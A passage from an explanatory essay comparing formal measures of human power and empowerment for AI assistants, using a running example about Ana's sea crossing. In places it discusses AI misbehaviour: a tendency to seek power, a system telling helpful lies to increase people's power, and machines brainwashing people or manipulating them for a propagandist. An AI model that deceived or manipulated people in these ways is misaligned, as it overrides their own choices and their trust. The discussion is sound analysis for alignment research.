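| Villager's | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.70 |
| Sailor's | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.525 |

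If she burned the boat, she would lose 0.075 under the villager's code and 0.15 under the sailor's, so changing the notation doubles the loss.

The choice of language can greatly change a goal's weight, even though, as computer scientists often reply, it matters only up to a constant. If two programming languages can each express any program, a fixed translator can convert descriptions in one into descriptions in the other, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most the translator's length. That difference is relatively small when the descriptions are millions of bits long. But if the translator takes 100 bits, one language can give a goal 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight that the other does, and the theorem doesn't rule this out for the goals we care about.

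Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average success across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the result depends drastically on the language used to measure simplicity. A suitable choice of language can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and an agent designed to be optimal under one language can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score under another. They also constructed a language in which such an agent never departs from a fixed routine, because it expects disaster if it does.

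Their theorems concern environments, but a weighted average over goals has the same weakness. If the description of "stay" is a single 0 and the description of every other goal starts with twenty 1s, "stay" gets almost all the weight and Ana scores nearly 1. If "swim to the mainland" has the description 0 instead, she scores nearly 0.

Nobody would honestly choose such a language. We could insist on one whose basic terms are the concepts people actually use, and Goodman answered his puzzle similarly. He thought we are right to prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning people have used it in many more past predictions. But words become entrenched because people have had reasons to use them. An island of fishermen will have short words for tides and nets, and perhaps none for a sabbatical, so measuring simplicity in their vocabulary will give more weight to goals their community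 already pursues.

Even in a sensible description language, a goal's simplicity is an odd guide to how much it matters. "Be as far north as possible" has a short description, and "run a shop that gives credit in a bad winter without going broke" has a longer one. If the second takes 50 more bits to describe, the first gets about a quadrillion times the weight. A fixed distribution does protect a measure against people who change what others want, but so would a fixed list of goals chosen for their importance.

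### Reading the goals off the world model

The last possibility is to have no separate list of goals. Heitzig and Potham worry that a list is open to mistakes and manipulation, so in an appendix they suggest making every state in the system's world model a goal. We then ask how well Ana could bring about each state, and nobody has to judge whether it is likely, reasonable or simple.

This is much stricter than their general requirement that each state belong to at least one goal. A family containing only the goal "any state at all" would meet the general requirement, and everyone would always score 1.

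Making every state a goal also simplifies the calculation. If we leave out an exponent that favours reliable goals, Ana's total at any moment is 1 for the state she is in, plus a discounted contribution from each possible next state. Before discounting, each contribution is her chance of reaching that state if she aims for it, multiplied by the total she would have there. We can calculate the total by working backwards from the end of the model, without listing the goals. The shortcut assumes that she pursues a distant goal by aiming at one next state after another, so how she aims at tomorrow's state cannot depend on which state she wants to reach the day after.

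Suppose a simple model has three final states, with Ana in the village, in her own shop or on the next island. If we ignore discounting and the states along the way, her scores add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, and burning the boat would lower the total by 17 per cent. A more detailed model might record which of four coves she lands in. If she could choose her cove and reach any of them with probability 0.3, the total would be 1 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.7, and burning the boat would lower it by 44 per cent. Another model might ignore the coves but distinguish ten kinds of shop, each with a 0.5 chance. The total would then be 6.3, and burning the boat would lower it by only 5 per cent.

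So choosing the weights now means choosing how finely to divide states, just as counting options depended on how finely we divided the options. The one improvement is that, with a plain sum, extra detail adds nothing unless Ana can affect it. If she had no control over where she landed, her chance of reaching each of the four coves would be 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075, and together they would still contribute 0.3. But the colour of the train would still count if she could choose it.

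The structure of the model affects the weights in other ways. Heitzig and Potham's proposal is most convenient for a tree-shaped model, in which no two histories lead to the same state. In such a model, reaching the island by the northern route and reaching it by the southern route are separate goals, so the crossing counts twice.

In such a tree, the number of states can also grow every day. If Ana had two reliable choices each day, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states ten days from now. Even with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, those states would contribute about 357 to her total, compared with 1 for today's state. Her total would then depend more on how many days ahead the model covers than on almost anything in her present life.

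Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail among the possible sources of wishful thinking. Choosing the level of detail for accuracy may not solve this, because the distinctions a model needs to predict well can differ from those people care about. A model of Ana's harbour might need sixteen wind directions to predict where a boat will drift, but no record of whether her customers trust her. If she could choose which wind to sail in, the winds would multiply her goals by sixteen, while running a trusted shop would not be a goal. To correct this, someone would have to add the customers' trust and merge the winds, on the grounds that people might reasonably care about trust but not wind direction.

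## Turning many goals into one number

However we choose Ana's goals, we get a list of scores. We could average them, check whether any has fallen, or raise each to a power and add them up. These methods can give different answers about whether a change makes her more powerful. A fourth measure, empowerment, doesn't use goals.

### Averaging

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, so they needed a definition of power. They represent a goal as a reward function, R, which here gives the agent a fixed number each time it is in a given state. V*(s) is the largest total it can expect from state s onwards if it follows the best possible policy, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. Then

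POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V*(s) − R(s)

where the average is over reward functions drawn at random from some distribution. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1. If Ana can only stay in the village, her POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. If she can also move to the next island and live there, she gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. If she can visit the island but has to come home every other day, her POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. Being able to visit the island therefore adds half as much to her POWER as being able to live there.

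POWER has the problem of the twelve soldiers because it assumes the best possible policy, although an appendix to the paper relaxes this assumption. Averaging C(s,g), as we did to get Ana's 0.6, also avoids the problem.

POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, an agent has the greatest possible POWER once it has been shut down. Turner and colleagues prove that in suitably structured environments, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer under most distributions. This result helps with general claims about what machines tend to do, but we can't use it to choose a distribution for Ana.

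In an average, a gain on one goal can also make up for a loss on another. If her chance of opening a shop rose by 0.1 and her chance of crossing fell by 0.1, her average would stay at 0.6.

### Requiring that no goal gets worse

Turner's non-obstruction condition does not allow such trades, because switching the system on must not lower the person's score for any goal in the set. In practice we would allow tiny losses and set a time limit, such as a year.

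He illustrates this with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI system. If she leaves it off, she can choose donuts or dogs. If she switches it on, the system chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and she has no further say.

There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties. Suppose she scores 1 for getting her favourite, 0.5 for her second choice and 0 for her last. The last two rows of the table show variants of the game in which the system gives her a choice.

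| What happens | Rankings for which she does worse than with the system off | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| System stays off | – | 0.83 |
| System always picks pancakes | 4 of 6 | 0.5 |
| System always picks donuts | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| System always picks dogs | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| System lets her choose pancakes or donuts | 2 of 6 | 0.83 |
| System lets her choose any of the three | 0 of 6 | 1 |

Every action the system can take in the original game is obstructive for at least one of the six rankings, because the system has to pick one outcome without knowing what she wants. It could be non-obstructive for all six if the game also allowed it to let her choose.

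The fifth row shows how the condition differs from an average. The system takes away dogs and adds pancakes, so the average stays the same, but anyone who likes dogs best does worse.

Non-obstruction does not require weighting the goals. If no goal becomes less attainable, no weighted average can fall, but if even one does, some set of weights makes the average fall. Splitting a goal into several equally attainable versions makes no difference either, because the condition holds for all of them if it holds for one.

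Almost any real change fails this condition because it makes some goal harder. A ferry to the next island would help Ana cross but make it harder to fish alone in the channel. We would have to either reject the ferry or leave the fishing goal out, which brings back the problem of choosing the goal family. The condition also gives only a yes or no, so it cannot rank two ferries that both fail it.

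The result also depends on what would happen with the system off. Turner acknowledges that if another disaster were about to ruin everyone's prospects, a system that ruined them first could count as non-obstructive.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham derive their measure, individual power, from seven axioms:

1. Only the scores matter, not which goals they belong to.
2. Raising any score raises power, and small changes in scores have small effects.
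3. If a goal has the same score in two situations, that score does not affect which situation gives the person more power.
4. Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
5. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
6. Multiplying all the scores by the same discount does not change which of two situations ranks higher.
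7. If two parts of a person's life are independent, her power over both together is the sum of her power over each.

The first four axioms require us to apply some function f to each score, add up the results, and apply another function F to the total. The fifth requires f to curve upwards, so that going from 0.5 to 0.6 counts for more than going from 0.2 to 0.3.

The sixth rules out most such curves. Take f(x) = x + x², and compare one goal with a score of 1 to three goals with scores of 0.4. The single goal ranks higher, 2 to 1.68. But if a delay multiplied every score by 0.3, the three goals would rank higher, 0.403 to 0.39. Only powers, x^ζ with ζ greater than 1, avoid such reversals. The seventh axiom makes F a logarithm, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The result is

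I(s) = log₂ (sum of C(s,g)^ζ over all goals g in G)

A base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits, so two such goals give her 1 bit and four give her 2.

With ζ = 2, the squares of Ana's scores add up to 1² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 1.34. Her individual power is log₂ 1.34, or about 0.42 bits. The table compares four situations.

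| Ana's situation | Average | Individual power | Is any goal worse than now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.60 | 0.42 bits | – |
| The harbour master burns her boat | 0.50 | 0.32 bits | Yes |
| Lessons raise her chance of crossing to 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.80 bits | No |
| Her chance of a shop rises to 0.6 and of crossing falls to 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.49 bits | Yes |

All three methods agree on the boat and the lessons but give different results for the last row, where the average stays the same, individual power rises, and the change fails the non-obstruction test.

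The rise comes from the fifth axiom. Heitzig and Potham defend it by saying that a person is more powerful if she can choose between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses. If each toss decides between a different pair of outcomes, there are four outcomes, and she can achieve any one of them with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2 that gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two certain outcomes.

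This is convincing for coin tosses, but the axiom also favours taking capability away from Ana's hardest goal. If we moved all of it from the crossing to the shop, her scores would be 1, 0.8 and 0, and her power would rise to 0.71 bits. When Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people, they do the opposite and favour transfers to whoever has less. They have reasons for treating goals and people differently, but those reasons may not reassure someone with an unusual and difficult goal.

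### How much reliability should count

The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Ana's power is about 0.60 bits if ζ is 1.5, 0.42 if it is 2 and 0.20 if it is 3.

Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 from symmetry. Suppose a boat will land on one of four islands, and the only goals are to reach each of them. If Ana can steer wherever she likes, she has 2 bits of power. If the current always carries her to the same island, she has 0. If the current is random, she has a 1/4 chance of reaching each island whatever she does. They suggest that nature then has all the power she had in the first case, so her score should be −2 bits, which requires ζ = 2. The symmetry is attractive, but the axioms don't require it.

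Suppose Ana can also choose to wear a red or a blue hat, and we count each combination of a hat and one of her other goals as a separate goal. By the seventh axiom, her power rises by exactly 1 bit, from 0.42 to 1.42. Losing her boat lowers her power by about 0.1 bits, so by this measure the choice of hat matters about ten times as much. We can avoid this only by leaving hats out of the goal family.

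### Splitting a goal

Dividing a goal into two can change the numbers without changing anything in Ana's life. Suppose we replace "open a shop" with "open a food shop" and "open a tackle shop", and she has a 0.5 chance of whichever she tries for. Then:

- her average falls from 0.6 to (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.575
- her individual power rises from 0.42 to log₂ 1.59, or about 0.67 bits

The average falls because shops are harder than her average goal and now make up half the list. Individual power rises because she has one more thing she might achieve. As with the red and blue trains, individual power would rise just as much if the two shops differed only in door colour.

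If Ana could not control which kind of shop she ended up with, the split would lower her power. Suppose she has a 0.25 chance of each kind, whichever she aims for. The squares now add up to 1 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.09 = 1.215, and her power falls to 0.28 bits. A plain sum would stay at 1.8. So when ζ is above 1, a more detailed list can lower people's measured power just by separating outcomes they can't choose between. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* warns that a family in which every goal is a single final state will behave badly when someone refines the world model.

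### How many options to offer

Because the scores allow for human mistakes, individual power can fall when someone has too many options, like the person facing a long row of buttons. With k buttons, her chance of pressing the right one is

e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1)

where β again measures how reliable her choices are. To find her individual power, we raise this to the power ζ, multiply by k and take the logarithm. Adding a button adds a goal but makes mistakes more likely for all the others. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two effects balance at

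k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the formula gives about 6.4, so six buttons are best.

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 bits |

If the person were more reliable, with β = 3, the best number of options would be about 19. But the answer also depends on ζ. With β = 2, the best number is about 13 when ζ = 1.5, and it grows without limit as ζ approaches 1. So an AI system that used this formula would decide how many options to offer based partly on evidence about the person and partly on a value judgement its designers had made in advance.

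A simple average would give a different result. If we fix a list of twenty goals and score any goal without a button as 0, the average is 0.09 with two buttons, 0.18 with six and 0.28 with twenty.

The 2025 version of the measure, with ζ = 2, was also tested in a small simulated grid where a robot could fetch a key and open a door that blocked a human's way. Every open cell counted as a possible goal, and the robot did not know which one the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. The calculation can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a tiny world, but the test is weak evidence for this particular formula because counting the cells the human could reach would also have favoured opening the door.

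### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* that needs no goals. It is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into future states. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Suppose Ana can press one of four buttons, each of which sends a ferry to a different island. Anyone who sees where the ferry goes can tell which button she pressed, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons sent it to the same island, her empowerment would be 0. With two buttons, two islands and a ferry that breaks down one time in ten, her empowerment would be 0.9 bits.

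To calculate empowerment, we imagine that a person chooses her actions with whatever frequencies would make the results most informative about those actions. This often means acting at random. Because it does not predict what she would actually do, empowerment does not account for her skills. The passenger alone in the cockpit has a lot of empowerment because different hand movements would send the plane to different places.

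Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate empowerment to individual power through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happened. In Turner's game, goal revelation is 0 if the system always picks pancakes, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the person wanted. It is also limited by how much her behaviour varies with her goals. If a hundred goals led to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer could learn at most 1 bit about the goal.

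They prove that each quantity in this list is no larger than the next:

1. a minimum calculated from individual power
2. goal revelation
3. the information that the person's actual behaviour carries into events
4. empowerment

In the first step, an observer guesses that Ana was pursuing whatever goal she achieved. He will be right at least as often as she succeeds, so if she would succeed at most of her goals, an observer must be able to learn a good deal from events about which one she has. This step assumes that all the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. The second step holds because her goal can affect the world only through what she does. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way she could behave, including the way she actually does.

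The guarantee can be weak. If we define Ana's three goals so that they cannot overlap and use ζ = 1, her scores guarantee about 0.21 bits of revelation out of a possible 1.58. With ζ = 2, they guarantee only 0.04 bits.

### Useless switches and swapped buttons

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues first show this with a person who has four possible goals, each to enter a different room. She has three steps to act. A robot can either let her use a board of seven switches that do nothing else, or let her move into the rooms.

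| | Switches work, doors don't | Doors work, switches don't |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0 | 1 |

With the switches, she can flip any of the seven or wait at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 histories, and log₂ 512 = 9. With the doors, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never enter any. That makes 13 histories, and log₂ 13 is about 3.70. A robot that maximized her empowerment would therefore give her the switches and keep her out of every room. Adding more switches or steps can make the gap as large as we like.

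Their second example shows that goal revelation can stay the same when the chance of success falls. Suppose Ana wants to reach either the northern or the southern island, and has a button for each. The ferry takes her where she wants to go with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down. If someone swaps the wires and she keeps pressing the buttons as before, her chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0 for both islands. But an observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal from where the ferry goes, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

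Her empowerment doesn't change either. This is partly defensible, since she could still reach either island by pressing the other button, and a real person would probably work that out after one trip. But if she gets only one trip, or a mistake has permanent consequences, the difference between having control and knowing how to use it matters a great deal.

### Random environments

These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how closely the measures agree in ordinary cases. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take one of eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. The five outcomes were also the possible goals, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal.

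The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they had to. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497, and the minimum calculated from individual power was 0.274.

The researchers then looked at which state scored highest on each measure in each environment. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the minimum in 41.8 per cent. In this simulation the minimum always rises with individual power, so goal revelation and individual power were also highest in the same state in 41.8 per cent of environments.

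They describe this as close to a coin flip, which slightly understates the agreement, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. On average, the state with the highest minimum had more goal revelation than about 96 per cent of the states in its environment. Empowerment and the minimum ranked about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order.

However, the simulation's setup made agreement more likely. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the useless switches, and nobody had swapped any buttons. The person never made mistakes, and each environment lasted only one step. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. We expect the measures to differ more in a world like Ana's, but we can't estimate how much from the simulation.

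### An estimate from logs

We cannot observe most of Ana's scores, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for goal revelation from the two rates that interaction logs could supply. If p is people's success rate at the goals they pursue and q is the rate expected by chance, then goal revelation is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For Ana, p was 0.6 and q was about 0.39, so the minimum is about 0.13 bits. Unlike the earlier minimum, this one allows goals to overlap.

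This figure is risky to use as a measure of the power people keep. With the working ferry, p is 0.9 and q is 0.45, which gives 0.65 bits. After the swap, p is 0 and q is still 0.45, which gives 0.86 bits. The figure rises when Ana loses all her ability to reach the island she wants, because failing every time is further from chance than succeeding nine times in ten. Anyone who uses it should at least check that p is larger than q, though looking at p alone would have been enough to see the problem here.

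Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the estimate for monitoring. They warn against training a system on it, because rewarding the system based on the estimate makes it unreliable as a measurement.

### The case for empowerment

Empowerment remains popular because an assistant can try to increase it without working out what anyone wants. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the hope is that such an assistant will help a person reach as many future states as possible, including the ones she turns out to care about.

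Maximizing empowerment is also becoming more practical. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes its main contribution as showing that agents can do this with a manageable amount of computation. Its proof assumes a perfect classifier, which real training does not produce.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing. If a language model can easily predict what a person will type next, her choice of those words can carry little information into the future, so the assistant writes them for her and leaves the less predictable parts to her. This is a sensible way to remove drudgery, but it has the same weakness as the switches, because a writer's choice of name for a minor character may be hard to predict yet make no difference to anything she cares about.

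An assistant that empowers one person can also disempower others. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* found this in 27 to 56 per cent of its generated environments. This is a problem for any measure that considers only one person, including individual power. Heitzig and Potham address it by adding up a penalty for each person that grows as her power falls. At one natural setting, if Ana and her neighbour each have 1 bit, no increase in the neighbour's power can make up for reducing Ana's to 0. A similar formula could combine people's empowerment.

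Some theorems also support empowerment. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues related "effective empowerment", a version easier to compute, to how well a person does on average across many goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts their result. If future rewards are given enough weight, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward across goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the environment.

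*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in models small enough to list every state, empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt, without practice, to a reward it has not met before. The theorem explicitly accounts for split states. If we divide "on the island" into two coves, each cove gets half the weight, and the variance of its random reward doubles. For someone who spends equal time in both, averaging the two independent rewards halves the variance, which cancels the effect of the split.

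These theorems are consistent with the example of the useless switches because they assume that a person is as likely to care about one part of the world as another, whereas none of the four goals in the example involves the switches. If every possible three-step history were a goal, someone who could bring about any of them at will would have 9 bits of individual power with the switches and 3.70 with the doors, the same as her empowerment. Defining empowerment without goals therefore does not avoid the choice of a goal family. Empowerment gives the same ranking here as counting every distinguishable history as a goal, and the objections to that family apply to empowerment too.

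Changing the goal family does not help with the swapped buttons. Both islands were already goals, and Ana reaches neither because she doesn't know the buttons are swapped. Empowerment measures what she could bring about if she knew which button to press, so it is more like her 0.95 chance of crossing with the best possible moves than her 0.3 chance with her own moves.

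## Whether the definition goes in a circle

C(s,g) depends on what Ana would do if she had a goal, so we need to know what it means to have a goal. We may also need to know which of her wants are really hers and, if a machine acts on her score, what that machine will do. Each of these seems to depend on something we were trying to measure, which would make the definition circular, although a definition can refer to itself and still work.

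### Vicious circles, regresses and joint definitions

A *vicious circle* is like the equation x = x, which is true of every number and so doesn't help us find x. "Ana can reach the island if and only if she would meet no obstacle that she can't overcome" has the same fault, because to apply it we must already know what she can overcome.

In an *infinite regress*, each answer depends on another, without end, as when we asked whether a person can try to try. In a *joint definition*, several terms get their meaning together. For example, we can't find x from either x + y = 10 or x − y = 4 alone, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3.

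A joint definition can still allow too many answers. For example, infinitely many pairs satisfy x + y = 10. The equation x = x² has two solutions, 0 and 1, and x = x + 1 has none. So when a term is defined by reference to itself, it is useful to ask how many answers fit.

Suppose a machine asks someone to confirm her order and starts again if her two answers differ. Her score x under Heitzig and Potham's formula then depends partly on itself: x = 0.794 + 0.176x. This circularity is harmless because the equation has only one solution, about 0.96.

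### Wanting something and being bad at getting it

Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1984 that to want something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He similarly defined belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

This deals well with false beliefs. If Ana thinks the next island is to the east when it is to the north, she will sail east and miss it. She still wants to reach it, because sailing east would get her there if she were right.

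The definition does less well with fear. Suppose again that Ana is sure to meet a squall, presses on 40 per cent of the time, and has a 0.75 chance of arriving when she does. She knows that turning back will not get her to the island. On a strict reading of Stalnaker's definition, an Ana who wanted to cross would therefore always press on, so the meaning of "want" alone would remove the effect of her fear and raise her chance from 0.3 to 0.75.

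If we relax the definition so that she can sometimes turn back while still wanting to cross, her behaviour no longer shows which goal she has. If her goal is to cross, she succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If it is to cross unless the squall puts her off, she succeeds 90 per cent of the time, because turning back also counts as success. She could be a timid sailor with the first goal or a fairly competent one with the second.

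We can judge Ana's competence only if we know what she was trying to do. It is therefore circular to argue that, because she is timid, her turning back was a failure of nerve and not a change of plan. That argument uses her competence to decide what she was trying to do.

Harms points out that we can describe anything as pursuing a goal, even a rock, which we could call an agent that wants to do nothing. He suggests talking about goals only when doing so gives a much shorter description of the behaviour. This excludes the rock, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot use brevity to identify which goal a person has.

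Formal models avoid the problem by treating goals as labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat two goals as distinct even if they lead to the same behaviour. In about a third of the states in their random environments, at least two goals did. Labels are enough for proving theorems, but we can't use them to determine when a real person counts as having a particular goal.

### Defining goals and competence together

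David Lewis had a general method for defining several terms at once, which he applied to the mind in 1972. He compared the method to a detective explaining a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill the victim, that X used to be the victim's business partner, that Y and Z met in a certain bar, and so on. He hasn't named any of them, but if only one trio of people fits the whole story, he has identified all three.

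For the mind, the story is what everybody knows about how people work. People who want something usually do what they think will get it. They are disappointed when they fail, and they tend to accept help. Frightened people often don't do what they want, and practice makes them less frightened. "Desire", "belief" and "skill" are names for whatever plays these parts in a person.

If Ana turned back, wept on the quay and booked a sailing lesson, she wanted to cross and lost her nerve. If she went off cheerfully to fish, she probably only wanted an outing. The definition isn't viciously circular, because the story connects her desires and skills to tears, lessons and squalls as well as to each other. It also lets us suppose that she wants to cross but is still afraid, which returns her chance to 0.3.

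However, the method doesn't determine whether Ana's wish is faint or passionate, because g specifies only what she wants, not how much she wants it. If she would press on 40 per cent of the time with a faint wish and 80 per cent with a strong one, her chance is 0.3 with the faint wish and 0.6 with the strong one. Heitzig and Potham's model has numbers for how habitual and how reliable her choices are, but these describe the person and her situation, not the strength of the goal, so someone still has to decide how much the imagined Ana wants to go.

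Two explanations may also fit Ana's behaviour equally well. She might turn back as often with a faint wish and ordinary courage as with a strong wish and little courage. To tell these apart, we would have to change something else. For example, an experienced companion would probably help her more if she were frightened than if she were half-hearted.

Lewis did not expect very different interpretations of a person to fit equally well. He wrote in 1974 that proving two such interpretations fitted perfectly would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not refute him, because they started from behaviour and simplicity, while he allowed all the physical facts about a person and further principles of interpretation.

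But one of the constraints he added in 1983 favours reasonable desires. For example, we should take people to want a long life, rather than a long life only if they weren't born on a Monday. This constraint is sensible and excludes the perverse explanation of Ana's fishing, but it means we need some idea of what is reasonable to want before we can say what anyone wants.

### What she would have wanted otherwise

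Suppose a man tricks Ana into buying a shop. Her purchase is poor evidence of what she wants, and if he also planted the wish for a shop, we might not count that wish as her own. To correct for this, we need to know what she would have wanted without his influence, which is another counterfactual about her.

Turner's proposal partly avoids the problem by describing manipulation as steering people towards some action in a way that would work whatever they preferred. We can test for this without knowing Ana's actual goal, by supposing that she has one goal and then another and checking whether her choices change.

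Suppose she will spend her savings on either a boat or a shop, and may talk to an adviser first.

| Adviser | Chance she buys the boat if she wants to sail | Chance she buys the boat if she wants a shop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A helpful friend | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A dishonest shop agent | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| An honest surveyor who finds that the hull is rotten | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

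The friend makes her choice depend more on what she wants, while the agent makes it depend less. Harms used the same idea to answer a reader who asked why his measure would not reward a machine for making Queen Alice order pizza if pizza was the easiest food to provide. If she orders pizza whatever her values are, the two terms of his formula are equal and her power is 0.

The surveyor's case shows that the test is incomplete. After she talks to him, her choice depends even less on her goal, but he has only told her the truth. Non-obstruction distinguishes him from the agent, because the agent reduces her chance of reaching the island, while the surveyor does not, since a rotten boat would not have got her there.

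This works for harmful manipulation, which is all Turner says non-obstruction prevents. Non-obstruction does not prevent helpful lies. Suppose ten neighbours could dredge the harbour, eight would be enough, and each would rather leave the work to the others. A machine tells each of them that the job will fail without her. They all turn up, the harbour gets deeper, and sailing becomes easier for everyone. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might create false beliefs in situations like this, because doing so could increase people's power. They suggest penalizing the system for the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its own model predicts.

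Changes in what Ana wants are harder to deal with. If we suppose that she wants to sail, we override whatever the agent has done to her wishes, which is why making someone love blue shoes did not affect her score for buying red ones. It is better to suppose that on Monday she wants to sail, and let her wishes change after that. If she ends up wanting a shop on Friday no matter what we suppose she wanted on Monday, someone has probably manipulated her.

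But a good argument can do the same. A nurse who explains what smoking does to the lungs may leave every version of Ana wanting to quit. To distinguish the nurse from a propagandist, we might ask what Ana would want after thinking freely. But thinking freely presumably means thinking without being manipulated, so the definition of manipulation would depend on itself.

Harms tried to avoid this by comparing the values a person would probably have if the machine acted with those she would probably have if it did nothing. The more these differed, the worse the machine scored. He called this method too simple from the start, because it would discourage a machine from even discussing the history of philosophy. It might also lead the machine to brainwash people to undo any change it had caused.

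Readers also found that the definition could give the machine a reason not to protect Ana from a propagandist, even if she asked it to. If he would change her values unless the machine stopped him, protecting her would make her values differ from what they would have been without the machine. In the extreme case, the machine might manipulate her on his behalf, to give her the values she would have had without it.

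Harms replied that we should compare over a short time. In this version, the machine has a tiny chance of freezing each minute, and we ask what Ana would value if it froze for just that minute. Her values would hardly change in a minute, so the machine could build her a fortress against propagandists if she wanted one. This is an improvement, but slow manipulation also changes very little in a minute. A machine that raised the probability that she wanted a shop by 0.001 a minute would raise it by 0.6 in ten hours. Only a large enough penalty for each tiny change would discourage this, and it would also discourage ordinary conversation.

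Another reader suggested that each instruction should allow a normal amount of influence, so "Teach me about philosophy" would permit as much influence as a typical teacher has. Harms thought this might work, but worried that limiting only the amount of influence, not the kind, could let a machine accept a propagandist's money to brainwash its student.

Ana's present wishes could also determine which influences on her future wishes are acceptable. But on Monday, Harms might hope that he will want to exercise on Tuesday, yet not trust a machine to rearrange his brain. A machine that served his wishes might rearrange it anyway if it was confident that his mistrust was unjustified. Harms thinks the machine should follow his instructions instead.

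One of Harms's critics concluded that his idea of a correctable machine depends heavily on "don't manipulate", which nobody yet understands well enough to formalize. Harms largely agreed. He would start with familiar tasks, try to list everything that would count as manipulation in them, collect uncontroversial examples, and train the machine to be passive elsewhere. The critic worried that such examples might mix several ideas of manipulation, leaving it to chance which one the machine learned.

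Examples can help us avoid the circularity, because people can recognize a lie or a threat without first working out what its victim would otherwise have wanted. Examples are less useful for judging the influence of Ana's neighbours, who sincerely tell her every day that village life is the only life worth having.

### Working backwards from the end

There seems to be another circle once a machine uses Ana's score to decide what to do. Her chance of success depends on what the machine will do, which in turn depends on her chance of success.

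Heitzig and Potham avoid this by assuming that the model ends after a limited number of steps and never returns to an earlier state. We can therefore calculate backwards from the end, as we did for the crossing, and work out the machine's decisions on the way. At each state we find, in this order:

1. what the machine does, from the long-term power that people would have in each possible next state
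2. Ana's attainment capability for each goal, from what the machine does and her scores in the next states
3. her individual power, from those scores
4. people's long-term power in this state, from their present power and the results for the next states

Nothing here depends on a result that we calculate later, so the apparent circle is a sequence with an end.

Suppose an assistant can train Ana this week, and she will sail next week. Her chance of success is 0.8 if it trains her and 0.2 if it does not. By next week the assistant has nothing left to do, so those two scores are fixed. An assistant that picks whichever option gives her more power will compare them and train her. Her score this week is therefore 0.8, if we ignore the discount for delay.

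The calculation also relies on the assumption, made in Heitzig and Potham's model, that Ana's behaviour can respond to what the assistant has already done, but not directly to its policy, which she cannot observe. Otherwise, she might turn up for training only if she predicted that the assistant would offer it, while the assistant offered it only if it predicted that she would turn up. Both predictions could be correct whether she came or stayed at home. Working backwards would not determine which outcome occurs, because neither side moves first.

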